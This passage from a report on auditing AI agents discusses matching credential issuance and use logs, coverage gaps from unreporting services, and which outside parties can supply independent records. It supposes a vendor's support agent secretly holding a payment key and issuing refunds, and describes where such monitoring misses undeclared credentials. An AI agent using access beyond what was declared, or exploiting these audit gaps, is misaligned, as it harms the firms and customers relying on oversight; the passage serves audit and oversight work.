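The 25% figure is probably too optimistic, even without any intent to hide. The services that don't report are likely to be old systems and outside websites, which are also the most likely to accept a password or a static key. The total of 40 also includes only the services the firm knows about, which may not include the supplier's portal.

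Missing fields reduce coverage further. If one entry in ten at the reporting services lacks a token identifier and the auditor discards those entries, the comparison has a 32.5% chance of missing a use picked at random (1 − 0.75 × 0.9). The auditor should keep these entries in the list of unmatched uses, even though this means more work.

The easiest improvement may be to use the firm's outbound gateway to block the ten services that provide no logs, rather than persuade their suppliers to provide them. A thief could still use a copied credential from outside the firm's network. If the agents need some of the ten services, the firm should first seek logs from those that can make payments or create credentials.

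If only 39 of a firm's 40 services report, the firm can't tell whether a claim about all 40 is true, because a violation at the last one would change none of the records. It would be more honest for the firm to limit its claim to those 39 and name the one it leaves out.

### Credentials that nobody uses

Matching can't reveal a credential like the portal password until somebody presents it, because until then the issuance and use logs are the same with or without it. By the same reasoning as in Zhao's proof, these logs can't support a claim about what the agent holds, even if all 40 services report. The operator should therefore use them to claim that the agent "presented no other credentials", not that it "had no other credentials".

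Other records may contain the password. The harness sent the email containing it to the model, and a ledger like that of Dai and colleagues would record that traffic. An auditor could search the traffic for the firm's known secrets, although this would miss any credential in a file that the model never read. The traffic also contains everybody's invoices and emails, so the auditor should run the search where the data is stored and take away only the matches.

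### Who can supply records about a suspected operator

If the auditor suspects the firm, someone outside the firm's control has to write at least one of the records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* makes whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates several agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across agents and organisations. This makes sense for routine work, because that party sees each handover. But that party is often the firm that operates the agents, so an auditor who suspects the firm has to collect and match the records independently.

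| Outside writer | What it can record | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Relying party, such as the bank | Every credential presented to it | Uses at other services, or which program used a shared key |
| Outside issuer | Every key it created for the operator | Who has copies |
| Model provider | What the harness sent to the model and received back | Actions that don't involve its model |
| Cloud host | Which addresses the agent's machines contacted | The contents of encrypted traffic, or activity on other machines |

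These records are more useful together. For the vendor whose support agent secretly has a payment key, the bank's log would show refunds under that key, and the model provider's copy might contain the tool calls that requested them. If the times and amounts match, the vendor can't plausibly blame another program. The cloud host's records could reveal a payment service that the vendor left off its declared list.

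Zhao suggests that standards should require each deployment to name a second writer for every class of consequential action and to compare the two records routinely. Buyers can already put this requirement in their contracts. They should ask who the second writer is and confirm that they, or an auditor they choose, can obtain its records.

Dai and colleagues tested the model provider in this role. Their ledger depended on an honest operator, so they also retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs. Every copy was identical to the ledger, and the comparison gave the same findings with either one. They had retrieved these copies within 24 hours. When they later added two more harnesses, the provider returned copies of only 426 of 584 calls. An auditor who may need such copies months later has to agree on access and storage with the provider before a dispute begins.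 A vendor that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has no outside provider to ask.
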